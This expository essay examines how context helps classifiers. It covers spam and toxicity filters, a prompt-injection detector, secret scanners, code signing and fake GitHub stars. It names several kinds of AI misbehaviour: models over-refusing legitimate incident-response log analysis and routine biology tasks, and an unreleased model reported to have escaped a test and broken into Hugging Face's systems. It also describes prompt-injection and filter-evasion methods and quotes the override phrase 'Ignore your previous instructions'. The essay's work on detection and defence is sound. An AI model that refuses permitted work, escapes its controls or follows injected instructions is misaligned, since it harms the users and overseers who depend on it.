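In the running example, the trigger flags 95 malicious requests and 9,999 benign ones. Suppose a corroborating token appears in 90% of the flagged malicious requests and 5% of the flagged benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 18. If the operator flags only requests that contain both the trigger and the corroborating token, 85.5 malicious requests and about 500 benign ones remain on average. Precision rises from 0.94% to 14.6%, and recall falls from 95% to 85.5%. The classifier flags about 9,500 fewer benign requests and misses 9.5 more malicious ones.

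Requiring the second token also makes its absence count as evidence that a request is benign, so a request with the trigger but without the second token goes through. The odds that such a request is malicious are about 1 to 1,000, but only while attackers keep writing as they did when the operator measured those odds. Attackers can easily leave the token out to avoid being flagged.

| Rule | Malicious requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Precision | Recall |
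|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% | 95% |
| Both tokens, 90% of triggering attackers use the second | 85.5 | 500 | 14.6% | 85.5% |
| Both tokens, 50% use it | 47.5 | 500 | 8.7% | 47.5% |
| Both tokens, 5% use it | 4.75 | 500 | 0.94% | 4.75% |

A monotone classifier offers no protection here, because the rule is already monotone.

How quickly attackers move down the table depends on whether they need the word. A list of stolen card numbers is worth as much without the words around it. But someone who wants a language model to write ransomware has to describe what the program should do, even if they vary the wording. Words that describe what the sender wants are therefore better corroboration than jargon that tends to accompany attacks.

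An operator can keep most of the benefit without letting the other requests through untouched. Microsoft suggests restrictive actions, such as blocking, for higher-confidence matches and milder ones, such as sending a notification, for lower-confidence matches. In the running example, the operator could block the 585 or so requests that contain both tokens and send the other 9,500 to a weaker model. This is worse for honest users than clearing their requests, but attackers gain much less by dropping the second token, because they get only the weaker model's answer.

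### Counting the same evidence twice

Several corroborating tokens should help more than one. Under Microsoft's *Create and manage custom sensitive information types*, higher confidence levels require more corroborating data. How much the extra tokens help depends on whether they carry new information.

Suppose the operator finds a second corroborating token that also has a likelihood ratio of 18 when measured by itself. If the two tokens occur independently within both malicious and benign requests, their ratios multiply to 324, which turns odds of 1 to 105 into about 3 to 1, a precision of 76%. But suppose they are near-synonyms, and among requests that already contain the first, the second appears in 95% of malicious ones and 80% of benign ones. The second token then adds a ratio of only about 1.2, and requiring both tokens along with the trigger gives a precision of 16.9%.

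The credit card rule avoids such double counting by grouping its evidence. "Credit card", "card number", "cardholder", the expiry date and the security code all belong to one group. One match from the group is enough, and further matches don't raise the confidence value. The grouping discards some information, since an expiry date and a security code together are probably stronger evidence than either alone, but it prevents a page full of synonyms from counting as more evidence than a single term.

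Double counting can also make a malicious message look innocent. In a spam filter that adds up word weights, many slightly innocent words can cancel one very suspicious word. For example, twenty words that each multiply the odds of malice by 0.8 would bring the running example's likelihood ratio of 95 down to about 1.1, which leaves almost no evidence of malice. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that adding 150 or fewer words typical of legitimate mail was enough to get half of the blocked spam past either of the two filters they tested.

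The added words did not change what the message was selling. They worked because an additive filter does not measure whether a word is related to the rest of the message. Twenty words from a paragraph about a family holiday are also heavily correlated, so the filter was in effect counting the same evidence twenty times, namely that part of the message resembled ordinary mail. A filter that gives no word a negative weight stops the padding from working, but it also blocks the ransomware recovery plan. To do better, a classifier has to use what the words mean together.

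### Using a phrase and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who writes "You are an idiot" uses the insult, while someone who writes "He called me an idiot" mentions it. People easily tell the two apart, but a rule that looks for the insult near a pronoun would flag both. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026), coders labelling social media comments followed a guideline that accusing someone of being hateful is not itself hateful, unless the accusation contains other degrading language.

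Quotation marks or the words "he called me" don't reliably show that a message is benign, because a sender can add them to anything. A better approach is to check whether the content would still cause harm when quoted. An insult does harm mostly when someone directs it at a person, so repeating it in a complaint to a moderator does little damage. Malicious code runs just as well when someone copies it from a lecture slide or a novel. Similarly, a request to explain why a ransom note frightened its readers only mentions the threat, while answering a request for working ransomware "as an example" would still produce working ransomware.

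The distinction is therefore most useful for words that do something merely by being said, such as threats, insults and commands. It also matters for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. A security newsletter may quote "Ignore your previous instructions" to warn its readers, while the same sentence on a web page may be a real attempt to take control of any agent that reads the page.

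### Does the previous comment help?

Sometimes the decisive words are outside the message. "No, I don't think so" is harmless by itself but unpleasant as a reply to "Don't they deserve some respect too?" For years, researchers have tested whether toxicity classifiers, which detect rude or abusive comments, work better when they are also given the parent comment, the one being replied to.

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of raters, only one of which saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were toxic only to the raters with context, and four only to those without it. The raters with context called just 16 comments toxic in total, so more than half of those had seemed harmless to the other group. Some of the disagreements may not be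 due to context, since different people labelled each version and people often disagree about toxicity.

The team then tested whether context helped classifiers and found no consistent improvement. Adding the parent comment's text to the input raised the area under the ROC curve from 79.3% to 81.9% for Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and from 78.1% to 81.7% for another strong model, but neither gain was statistically significant. The test could easily have missed a real effect, because only 151 of the 10,000 comments that raters had labelled in context were toxic, which left about 30 in each test set.

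Later work suggests that whether context matters depends on which comments one counts. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) measured how much seeing the parent comment changed people's ratings of each post. The benefit of giving a classifier the parent comment may be visible only among posts where that change is large. In an ordinary sample, these are so heavily outnumbered by posts that read the same either way that the average score barely changes. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews other studies, published both before and after 2020, with mixed results. Some teams gained between 2 and 6 points of F1 from article titles, usernames or earlier comments, while others found that generic context had no effect or made results worse.

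Tests on newer models have not settled whether context helps. Dencker and colleagues trained four language models on 7,388 pairs of comments and replies in English and Danish, once with the parent comment and once without. With the parent included, the best model's average F1 rose from 81.6 to 82.0, and another model's fell by 2.0 points. The best model's F1 rose only from 0.71 to 0.72 on judging whether each reply agreed with its parent, a task that seems impossible to do well without reading the parent. Either the replies alone contained most of the information needed, or the models made poor use of the parent. If the second explanation is right, the small gains reflect the models' limitations more than the value of context.

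Large language models can even do worse when they can see the parent comment. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared seven models with human raters on comments from news sites. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no form of "you" and 51% of those that contained four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven models flagged such comments too often.

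Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" and reran the comments to test whether the word itself was responsible. Haiku's flag rate on non-toxic comments fell from 18.8% to 15.8%, and the effect was larger where the edit removed two or three such words than where it removed one. The model was treating each repetition as further evidence, much as the additive filters do. Its flag rate on toxic comments also fell, from 65.0% to 60.7%, so "you" carries some information, but Haiku gave it too much weight.

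A reader who sees the parent comment can tell that "you" is often just the normal way to address the person being answered, but seeing the parent did not help Haiku. Replies deep in a thread contain more second-person words, and Haiku's toxicity estimates rose with depth while the human raters' estimates did not. Among replies, the gap between the two trends widened from 1.29 percentage points per level when Haiku read each comment alone to 1.59 points when it also saw the parent.

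These studies tested context on rudeness, not on break-ins, weapons or other attacks, and they used random or broadly chosen samples. A content classifier that consults context only after a trigger fires handles a narrower set of requests, many of them ambiguous. The 2021 results suggest that context should help most with such requests. The studies also provided only one previous comment as context, much less than is available to classifiers that read whole exchanges.

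### What models imagine when context is missing

A classifier that sees only a short message may fill in the missing context from associations it learned in training. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in comments that language models wrongly flagged as toxic. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged "Yes you are." when it saw the comment alone.

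The team first checked whether offensive words explained the errors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was more likely to flag a benign comment if it contained an offensive term. But 28,619 of the 30,000 benign comments that the team sampled from one collection contained no such term, and these comments produced roughly half of the model's false positives. Removing words from a list of triggers would therefore leave about half of the false positives.

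Next, Wang and colleagues collected short comments that contained no offensive terms but that a model had wrongly flagged. They asked the same model who was most likely to have written each comment and in what situation. They then measured whether the scene it described was closer in meaning to a given topic, such as politics, than the comment was. Each topic's score is the share of comments where the scene was closer to the topic minus the share where it was further away, so it ranges from +1 (always closer) to −1 (always further away). They repeated this with comments that the model had correctly cleared and compared the two sets of scores.

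Scenes for wrongly flagged comments featured debate, conspiracy and politics much more strongly than scenes for cleared comments, and education less. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes overall than GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, but its scenes moved further towards the charged topics.

The model may have invented the imagined scene only because someone asked for it, so the scene is not a record of how the model reached its verdict, and Wang and colleagues do not treat it as one. The team also took many of its topics from the scenes for wrongly flagged comments, so a difference in that direction was likely from the start. A separate experiment gives better evidence that topics affect the verdict, because adding a short topical prefix to comments measurably changed the false-positive rate.

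All of these models are now old, but the experiment suggests a practical reason to give a classifier real context, since the model may otherwise make up its own. It also shows a weakness, because if a few words about the topic can change a verdict, a sender can write those words whether or not they are true.

### Judging each sentence against its surroundings

Indirect prompt injection, an attack on AI agents, provides the most direct test of context in a security setting. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other document, hoping that an agent will read and obey them. "Send the payment to this account" may be an attack or part of a genuine invoice, depending on what the user asked the agent to do. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, August 2026) presents a detector that considers the user's query and the rest of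 the document. Most earlier filters looked only at the untrusted text.

The detector, called CAD, scores each sentence of a document and deletes the ones it judges malicious before the agent reads them. It uses an embedding model φ, which turns a piece of text into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. For a sentence s in a document D that the agent retrieved for query q, CAD computes two lists:

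φ(s) and φ(q + D) − φ(q + D without s).

The first list represents the sentence alone, and the second represents how much the sentence changes the meaning of the query and document together. A sentence that fits the task should change that meaning in an expected way, while an instruction from an outsider should stand out. A small neural network takes both lists as input and estimates the probability that the sentence is malicious.

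Liu and colleagues tested CAD on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and the harder AgentDyn. The static attacks used fixed wording. In the adaptive attacks, another language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using the results of earlier attempts against the defended agent. The table gives results on AgentDyn for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Static attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
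|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| PIGuard, a filter that reads only the untrusted text | 20.0% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
| CAD | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| CAD without the query | 28.3% | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| CAD without the surrounding text | 16.7% | 2.8% | 4.9% |

Removing the surrounding text made CAD block slightly more attacks, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many legitimate tasks. Without the rest of the document for comparison, the detector deleted too many harmless sentences. In this experiment, surrounding text mainly reduced false positives. On AgentDojo, where the tasks are simpler, removing either kind of context made little difference.

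It is uncertain how much context improves on judging sentences in isolation. Liu and colleagues didn't test a version of CAD with the isolated sentence alone, since each reduced version kept either the query or the surrounding text. The comparison with PIGuard is indirect, because the two filters also differ in design and training data, but the difference in their AgentDojo results is still notable. Both stopped every static attack there, but adaptive attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time against PIGuard and 8.0% against CAD.

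Reworded attacks could still get past CAD despite its use of context, so the team also trained it on paraphrased attacks. When these paraphrases had a weight of 5% in training, no adaptive attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.6% to 41.7%. On AgentDyn, the same weight reduced successful adaptive attacks to 1.6%, but the agent completed only 3.3% of its legitimate tasks. With a weight of 1%, the agent completed 26.1% of its legitimate tasks on AgentDyn, and 6.5% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

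CAD also has an advantage that many content classifiers lack. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can insert sentences into a document but cannot change the user's query or the rest of the text, so the context comes from other people and forging it would require a further break-in. An attacker who owns the whole web page would also control the surrounding text, but not the query. But when someone types a request directly into a chatbot, they usually write all of the context themselves.

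## File type and location

Many requests to AI systems come with files, whose type and location provide context. A file's declared type is the one its name or extension indicates, such as ".py" for a Python program. Its inferred type is the one software works out by reading the contents. Its location is the folder that holds it, which might contain tests, documentation or production code (the code customers use).

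The sender has complete control over a file's declared type, because renaming the file changes it without altering the contents. Location is only slightly more reliable. A classifier that can read the whole repository can confirm that a file is in a folder named "tests", but the author chose that name, and production code can still use the file. The classifier can also infer the type by testing whether the contents parse as Python, a server log or a DNA sequence. The sender usually controls the contents too, but can't change their type freely, since a Python program has to remain valid Python to run. Inference is less reliable for short fragments and for files that fit more than one format.

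### How secret scanners recognise a placeholder

Secret scanners provide the best measurements of how useful this context is. They search code for passwords and API keys (strings that give a program access to an online service) that developers have left there by mistake. Most scanners look for known key formats, random-looking strings, or both. Code contains many random-looking strings that aren't secrets, so false positives are common. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) found that five of nine scanners had precision below 7%. GitHub's scanner was the most precise, but its recall was only 6%.

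In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had security experts review a random sample of 2,000 hits from TruffleHog, a popular scanner. Fewer than 3.4% were real leaks. The rest were mostly default values, debugging information, repetitive strings and placeholders (dummy values that show where a real key should go).

Some placeholders are obvious from the string alone, such as "insert_your_key". Others look exactly like live keys, so the scanner needs context to tell them apart. A key in a tutorial is probably an example, while a configuration file is a normal place for a working password. The variable name also helps, since a random string assigned to "db_password" is more likely to be a secret than the same string assigned to "commit_hash". Commit hashes, which identify saved versions of code, were a major source of TruffleHog's false positives.

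A suggestive variable name can set off a scanner by itself. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) inserted generated keys into lines of code under the name "SECRET". The scanner's generic rules reacted to the name, so it appeared to catch every key, which hid the failures of the rules for specific kinds of key. Those failures became visible only after Mishra switched to the neutral name "cfg_value". A name like "SECRET" helps recall, but it also makes the scanner flag placeholders stored under it.

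For some keys, the scanner can check with the issuing service whether the key still works, without relying on the file's name or folder. But according to GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, 46% of critical leaked secrets have no such check. These often include passwords and private keys, so context matters most for them.

### Precision with and without context

Wang and colleagues measured the value of context by adding it in stages. Their system, Argus, uses language models to review possible keys that TruffleHog flags. It first checks the key itself for placeholder words and formatting errors, then the surrounding text for signs that the key is only an example, and finally where the project uses the key. In one case, Argus classified a private key as real after finding that payment code was loading it.

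The test set contained 97 hits, a little over half of them real secrets.

| What Argus examines | False positives | Missed secrets | Published precision and recall | Recalculated precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key alone | 19 | 4 | 79.6%, 94.9% | 73%, 93% |
| The key and surrounding text | 15 | 7 | 83.3%, 91.5% | 77%, 88% |
| The key, surrounding text and use in the project | 2 | 3 | 96.4%, 94.6% | 96%, 95% |

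The published figures for the first two rows appear to count correctly dismissed placeholders as detected secrets, so the last column applies the usual definitions to the error counts in the table. Those counts are the ones that reproduce the published percentages.

Reading the surrounding text removed four false positives but caused three more misses. Checking how the project used the key removed another 13 false positives and reduced the misses from seven to three. A comment such as "example only" can be wrong or out of date, while a key that the payment system loads is almost certainly live. The way a key is used is also harder to disguise, because the program needs the key to work.

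The test set is small, and real secrets are much more common in it than in ordinary scanner output. If only 3.4% of hits were real and Argus made errors at the same rates, precision would be about 7% for the key alone, 8% with surrounding text and 41% with all three kinds of evidence. The last figure is especially uncertain because it depends on just two false positives.

The same adjustment matters for other published results. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o candidate strings with 200 characters of surrounding code. After seeing several worked examples, the model reached 93.3% precision and 94.7% recall on a test set in which half the strings were real secrets. Only 15,084 of the 97,479 strings in the full collection were real, and at that proportion the same error rates would give a precision of about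 72%. These results show how well the model performs with context, but not how much the context helps.

Context can also disappear before the scanner reads the file. Websites often send browsers minified JavaScript, which has had its spacing removed and many of its names shortened so that pages load faster. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on 194 known credentials in live web applications. Titus, which parses code to find context, found 40 of them and produced 11 false positives, giving it 78.4% precision but only 20.6% recall. SecretFinder, which matches patterns without context, produced 1,402 false positives. A scanner that requires contextual evidence will therefore miss many real secrets in files that have lost it.

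### What scanners miss in test folders

Test code is full of fake passwords, so skipping it is an easy way to reduce false positives. When GitHub built an AI scanner for passwords, its engineers excluded media files, as well as code files whose path contained "test", "mock" or "spec", according to *Finding leaked passwords with AI*. They expected that such files would never contain credentials or that the model would not understand them, and they also wanted to save computing power.

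GitHub reports that false positives fell by 94% in some cases, with very few real passwords missed. That figure covers all the changes made during development, including new prompts and a second model to confirm the findings, so it doesn't show how much the exemption contributed.

The exemption has since become broader. GitHub's *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024) listed six extensions for code files, and its current documentation, *What is an Application Card?*, lists eleven. The documentation warns that the scanner may not detect secrets in test code, but there seems to be no public figure for how many real passwords it misses there. Users can't estimate the number from their alerts, because exempt files don't produce any.

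Some of those passwords will be live, because a test of a payment system or database may need a working account. A thief can use that account's password as easily as one from production code. The rule can also exempt files unrelated to testing. If GitHub applies it literally, files in a folder named "latest" are exempt because the word contains "test".

Exempting some files from scanning may remove many alerts but improve precision only slightly. Suppose a secret scanner produces 1,000 alerts, 34 of them for real secrets, and test files account for 400 of the alerts but only four of the real secrets. Skipping test files removes 40% of the alerts, but precision rises only from 3.4% to 5%, and recall falls to 88% of its earlier level. Most of the remaining alerts are false because the other folders also contain many placeholders.

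Secret scanners can rely on file and folder names more safely than most content classifiers can, because a developer who leaks a password by accident has no reason to disguise it, while an attacker has reason to disguise malicious content. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined 12 AI tools that search code for security flaws and found that some skip files because of their declared type or location, in several cases without telling the user. An attacker who can give a file a type or location that is always skipped doesn't need to fool the model, because the model never reads the file.

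### When the evidence sets off the filter

File context can also make a harmless request look malicious. A coding assistant may read whole files to answer a short question, so most of the text that reaches the classifier can come from someone other than the user. "Explain what this program did to our server" is a request for help with defence, but the program may contain many tokens that trigger the classifier. If the classifier treats the file and the question similarly, thousands of suspicious lines in the file can outweigh the user's one-sentence request.

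*The Safety Penalty*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes such a case at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its main cloud-based language model, the model refused. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions, and Talos says the switch delayed the company's response.

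Talos was not part of that investigation, but Hugging Face had already published its own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It explains that the team had to submit large numbers of real attack commands and other traces left by the intruder. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The disclosure does not mention a delay. Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

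If Fable refused log analysis, which Anthropic's July scheme treats as benign, the refusals were false positives by the company's definition. It is unclear from the accounts whether a separate classifier or the model itself was responsible, and nobody reports asking the same questions without the attack commands. The logs are still the most likely cause, since the investigators couldn't leave out the suspicious text.

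Talos argues that AI companies should let security teams set their own safeguards. Its concern about delays is reasonable, although Cisco sells security products and has a commercial interest in how defenders use AI. In a follow-up, *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Talos warns that an attacker could derail an investigation by causing refusals, by accident or on purpose. The intruder wrote many of the commands in the log, so a classifier that counts them against the investigator is judging the investigator by the intruder's text.

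#### Biological data in the prompt

Biologists also send AI systems long files that aren't prose. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by the biology software company LatchBio, reports a 2026 test of six open classifiers on 33 hazardous tasks and 40 routine ones. LatchBio put each task's data file directly in the prompt. The table converts the company's percentages into counts where necessary.

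| Classifier | Hazardous tasks flagged, of 33 | Routine tasks flagged, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 | 11 |
| Nemotron | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3Guard | Not stated | 14 |
| WildGuard | Not stated | 11 |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold | 8 | More than 20 |
| Shieldstral, most lenient threshold | 0 | 0 |

Nemotron's row is doubtful. By these counts it got 38 of the 73 tasks right, or 52%, but LatchBio also gives it an overall score of about 28%.

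Even a sample this small can reveal large differences. Llama Guard 4 flagged 25 hazardous tasks and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged eight, a gap too wide to explain by chance. The sample also shows that Llama Guard 4 blocks a lot of routine work of this kind. Its 22 false positives imply a false positive rate between 40% and 69% (95% confidence interval).

It is much harder to tell whether Llama Guard 4 can separate hazardous tasks from routine ones. It flagged 76% of the hazardous tasks and 55% of the routine ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, and a difference of that size could be chance. LatchBio ran each task three times and used the majority verdict, which makes the verdicts steadier but doesn't increase the number of tasks. Every task included its data file, so the results can't show whether the files caused the errors. The results also don't measure the precision of these classifiers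 in ordinary use, where hazardous tasks would be far rarer than 33 in 73.

### Using type to choose the checks

A classifier can use the inferred file type to decide which checks to run. If a file parses as code, the classifier can analyse what the code does. If it contains a DNA sequence, a specialised tool can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens, which is more suitable than having a language model read thousands of letters. If it looks like a server log, the classifier can focus on what the user wants done with the log and what the answer would contain.

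Recognising that a file is a log should not by itself lower the malice score, because the same log could accompany a question about which accounts an intruder reached or a request to improve the intruder's program. When the inferred file type is uncertain, the system can run the checks for every plausible type.

A classifier can safely use a file's declared type to add checks, but should not use it to remove any. If a file has a Python extension but looks like ordinary prose, the classifier can examine it as both. An attacker who changes the extension can then cause extra work, but can't avoid the checks that the file's contents call for. For honest users, this rule adds only some delay and a few more false positives.

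A finding's location can help decide how urgently someone should look at it. GitHub already lists passwords found by its AI scanner separately from its other alerts. A scanner could also list findings from test folders separately, so that fake passwords don't crowd out more serious alerts and developers can still find any real password they left there.

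## Repository provenance and reputation

Provenance is where a file or repository came from and who is responsible for it. The sender chooses a file's name and folder, but a classifier can check parts of its provenance against records that other people keep. However, "a trusted repository" can mean several things.

| What people mean by "trusted" | What software can check | What a good result proves | What stays unknown |
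|---|---|---|---|
| A known owner | The hosting platform's record of which account controls the repository | That account can change the repository | Whether the person sending the request holds that account |
| A known author | Signatures on commits (saved sets of changes) | Someone with the author's secret key signed the changes | Whether the author meant well |
| Unaltered content | The publisher's signature on a release | The file is identical to the one the publisher signed | Whether the file was harmless at the time |
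| Popularity | Stars, downloads and other projects that depend on it | The repository has had attention | Whether the attention was genuine |

A repository's provenance and reputation don't show what someone wants to do with its code. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to adapt a module from a famous public penetration-testing toolkit with a reputable owner, signed commits, unaltered releases and thousands of stars. A tester working for a bank and a thief planning to rob it can both download the toolkit, and both copies pass every check. If testers and thieves use it equally often, its provenance has a likelihood ratio of 1.

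Provenance is more useful to an antivirus product than to a content classifier, because the antivirus product only has to decide whether a program is safe to run. Antivirus makers have also dealt with forged and stolen code signatures for decades, so most of the measurements come from them.

### How software checks a signature

A publisher who wants to sign programs first creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key to give out. A certificate authority, a company that vouches for identities, then issues a certificate linking the publisher's name to the public key. To sign a program, the publisher computes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one byte of the file, and signs the hash with the private key.

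The checking software recomputes the hash of the file it received. It uses the public key to confirm that the signature matches that hash, then checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate and has not revoked it. Many signatures also include a timestamp from an independent service, which keeps them valid after the certificate expires.

A build attestation applies the same method to the step from source code to finished program. A build service compiles the program and signs a statement listing the program's hash, the repository and version of the source code, and the build instructions. The checker compares the hashes, verifies the service's signature and confirms that the repository is the expected one. The repository check matters most because a reputable service will also compile malware from an attacker's own repository and issue a genuine attestation for it. An attestation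 identifies the source code a program was built from, but it isn't evidence that anyone has read that code.

The visible text in a repository has no such protection. Git, the system that most repositories use to record changes, accepts whatever author name, email address and date the committer supplies. Anyone can paste in a standard licence or write whatever they like in the README, the page that introduces a project. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) shows a repository whose README suggested a blockchain application but whose code stole cryptocurrency.

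This distinction is easy to lose when the classifier is a language model, because the model receives everything as text and cannot verify a signature by reading it. Ordinary software has to run the check and pass the result to the classifier through a channel that the sender can't write to. Otherwise, the sender could forge the result by typing "signature verified".

### Credit for unchecked signatures

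In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras tested whether antivirus products check signatures. They took five ransomware samples, each already detected by 56 to 58 products. They made two copies of each sample and gave every copy an expired certificate and signature taken from another program. The signatures couldn't match the files, so a product that checked them properly would not have treated the files as more trustworthy.

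Even so, 34 products that detected the original ransomware missed at least one of the ten copies, and three of them missed eight. The detection rate fell by an average of 20.7%. Kim and colleagues think the products were using signatures to decide which files to scan first, to save time, and that many had implemented the check incorrectly. Two of the companies confirmed the fault. Windows showed the same warnings as for an unsigned program but still let the user run the file.

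Those products may have improved since, but malware with invalid signatures is still common. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 1,330,838 signed malware files and a larger number of merely unwanted signed programs, such as adware. Their counts show how much of the malware would pass increasingly strict signature checks.

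| What the checker requires | Signed malware files that qualify | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any signature | 1,330,838 | 100% |
| A matching signature and a certificate from a recognised authority | 228,206 | 17.1% |
| A pass on Microsoft's full check, including revocation | 91,346 | 6.9% |

If nearly all signatures on benign programs pass the full check, passing it is about 15 times stronger evidence that a program is benign than merely having a signature. The check takes little computing time, and few other ways to strengthen such evidence would take less.

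The table doesn't give the likelihood ratio, because it leaves out unsigned malware. One of the team's two sources was VirusShare, a public malware collection. It released 6,946,816 files over four years, and 176,968 of them (2.5%) ended up in the study as signed Windows programs. The share of Windows malware with a signature must be higher than that, because the collection isn't limited to Windows programs.

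### Genuine signatures on malicious programs

Attackers have also responded to better checks. Zhao and colleagues sorted abuse of valid certificates into stolen keys, stolen identities and invented identities. They found four times as many files signed through such abuse from 2017 to 2023 as from the seven years before. They could identify the method for only about 5% of the malware with certificates from recognised authorities, so the overall share of each method is uncertain.

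Kim and colleagues investigated a smaller sample by hand and found 189 malware files with correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. They judged that attackers had obtained an honest publisher's key in 72 cases. In another 27, a certificate authority had issued the certificate to an impostor, who usually posed as a real company or person and sometimes used a shell company.

Three more certificates belonged to developers who didn't know that a virus called Induc had infected their computers. Induc inserted itself into the programs they compiled, which they then signed and shipped. The team found Induc on 93,016 machines, only 180 of which belonged to developers. In these cases the owner, author and signature were genuine, and the publisher meant no harm, but the program was still malicious.

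A stolen key is especially useful to an attacker because the publisher's good record comes with it. According to Zhao and colleagues, 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign benign programs after the theft. Malware signed with stolen keys was first detected on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 25 days for malware signed under a stolen identity. The comparison doesn't control for other differences between the two groups, such as the attackers' skill.

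The authority can remedy this by revoking the certificate, but it also has to choose the date from which signatures stop counting. A date that is too early invalidates the signatures of legitimate programs, while one that is too late leaves some malware with valid signatures. A year after the antivirus experiment, *The Broken Shield*, by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, reported that authorities were getting these dates wrong, which left signed malware valid even after revocation. Authorities often don't revoke at all. They had revoked 17.6% of the 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities that Zhao and colleagues found on malware. The figure in the 2017 sample was 24.3%, but the two teams gathered their samples so differently that this may not be a real decline.

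Revocation also fails if the same person can come back under another name. Zhao and colleagues grouped certificates that appeared to belong to the same holder, and 3,484 of the 12,989 groups contained more than one certificate, often with slightly different spellings of the name. They found 315 cases of malware that got around revocation this way. A bad record is therefore a weak incriminating signal wherever new names are easy to get. An operator can do little about this except give an unknown publisher no credit until it earns some.

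### What email filters can verify

Spam filters have the same problem, since a sender can write anything in the "From" line of an email. Three standards now protect it. Under SPF, the owner of a domain (such as example.com) publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server signs the message, and the receiver checks the signature using a public key from the domain's published records. DMARC requires the domain that passed one of those checks to match the domain in the "From" line, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

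A pass shows that whoever controls the domain authorised the message. But spammers can buy a domain, publish the right records and pass all three checks, so a pass by itself is poor evidence that a message is wanted.

Email authentication is useful mainly because it lets a filter judge each domain by its own past behaviour. Without it, a filter that trusted a bank's domain would also trust anyone who put that domain in the sender address. A new domain starts with no history. A failed check can also be informative if the domain's mail normally passes, although some forwarded messages fail for innocent reasons.

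Code signing also works best when the signature establishes who the publisher is and the publisher's history determines how far to trust them. At the time of the 2017 study, Microsoft's SmartScreen, which warns Windows users about suspicious downloads, sometimes accepted proof of identity in place of a history. Publishers with ordinary certificates had to build up a reputation before the warnings stopped, while those who had passed a stricter identity check got one immediately. A stricter check makes impersonation harder, but it can't show how a publisher with no track record will behave.

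### Bought popularity

GitHub users star repositories to bookmark them or show appreciation, and many developers consider star counts when choosing software. Stars are also for sale, usually in batches of 50 or 100. He et al. searched the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two signs of paid starring: accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within short periods. A merchant's accounts must star in such groups to deliver orders on time.

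The researchers found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. To separate likely buyers from bystanders, they kept only repositories where suspected fake stars made up more than 10% of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and outnumbered the real ones. This left 18,617 repositories. At the peak, in July 2024, these campaigns involved 16.7% of all repositories that received 50 or more stars that month. If a classifier had treated 50 new stars that month as a sign of respectability, about one in six of the repositories it credited would have been suspected buyers.

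Nobody outside GitHub can prove that a particular star is fake, so Hao He and colleagues tested their detection method indirectly. It detected 81% of the 847 repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories it had identified were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. They infer that most of the missing repositories were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. That's plausible, but the contents disappeared with the repositories, so the inference relies mainly on their names and on similar repositories that survived. GitHub also removes pirated software for breach of copyright.

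Fake stars are unreliable evidence against a repository, because merchants' accounts also star popular projects to look normal. Before the team removed likely bystanders, its list contained 26,254 repositories. An attacker could also buy stars for someone else's project to discredit it.

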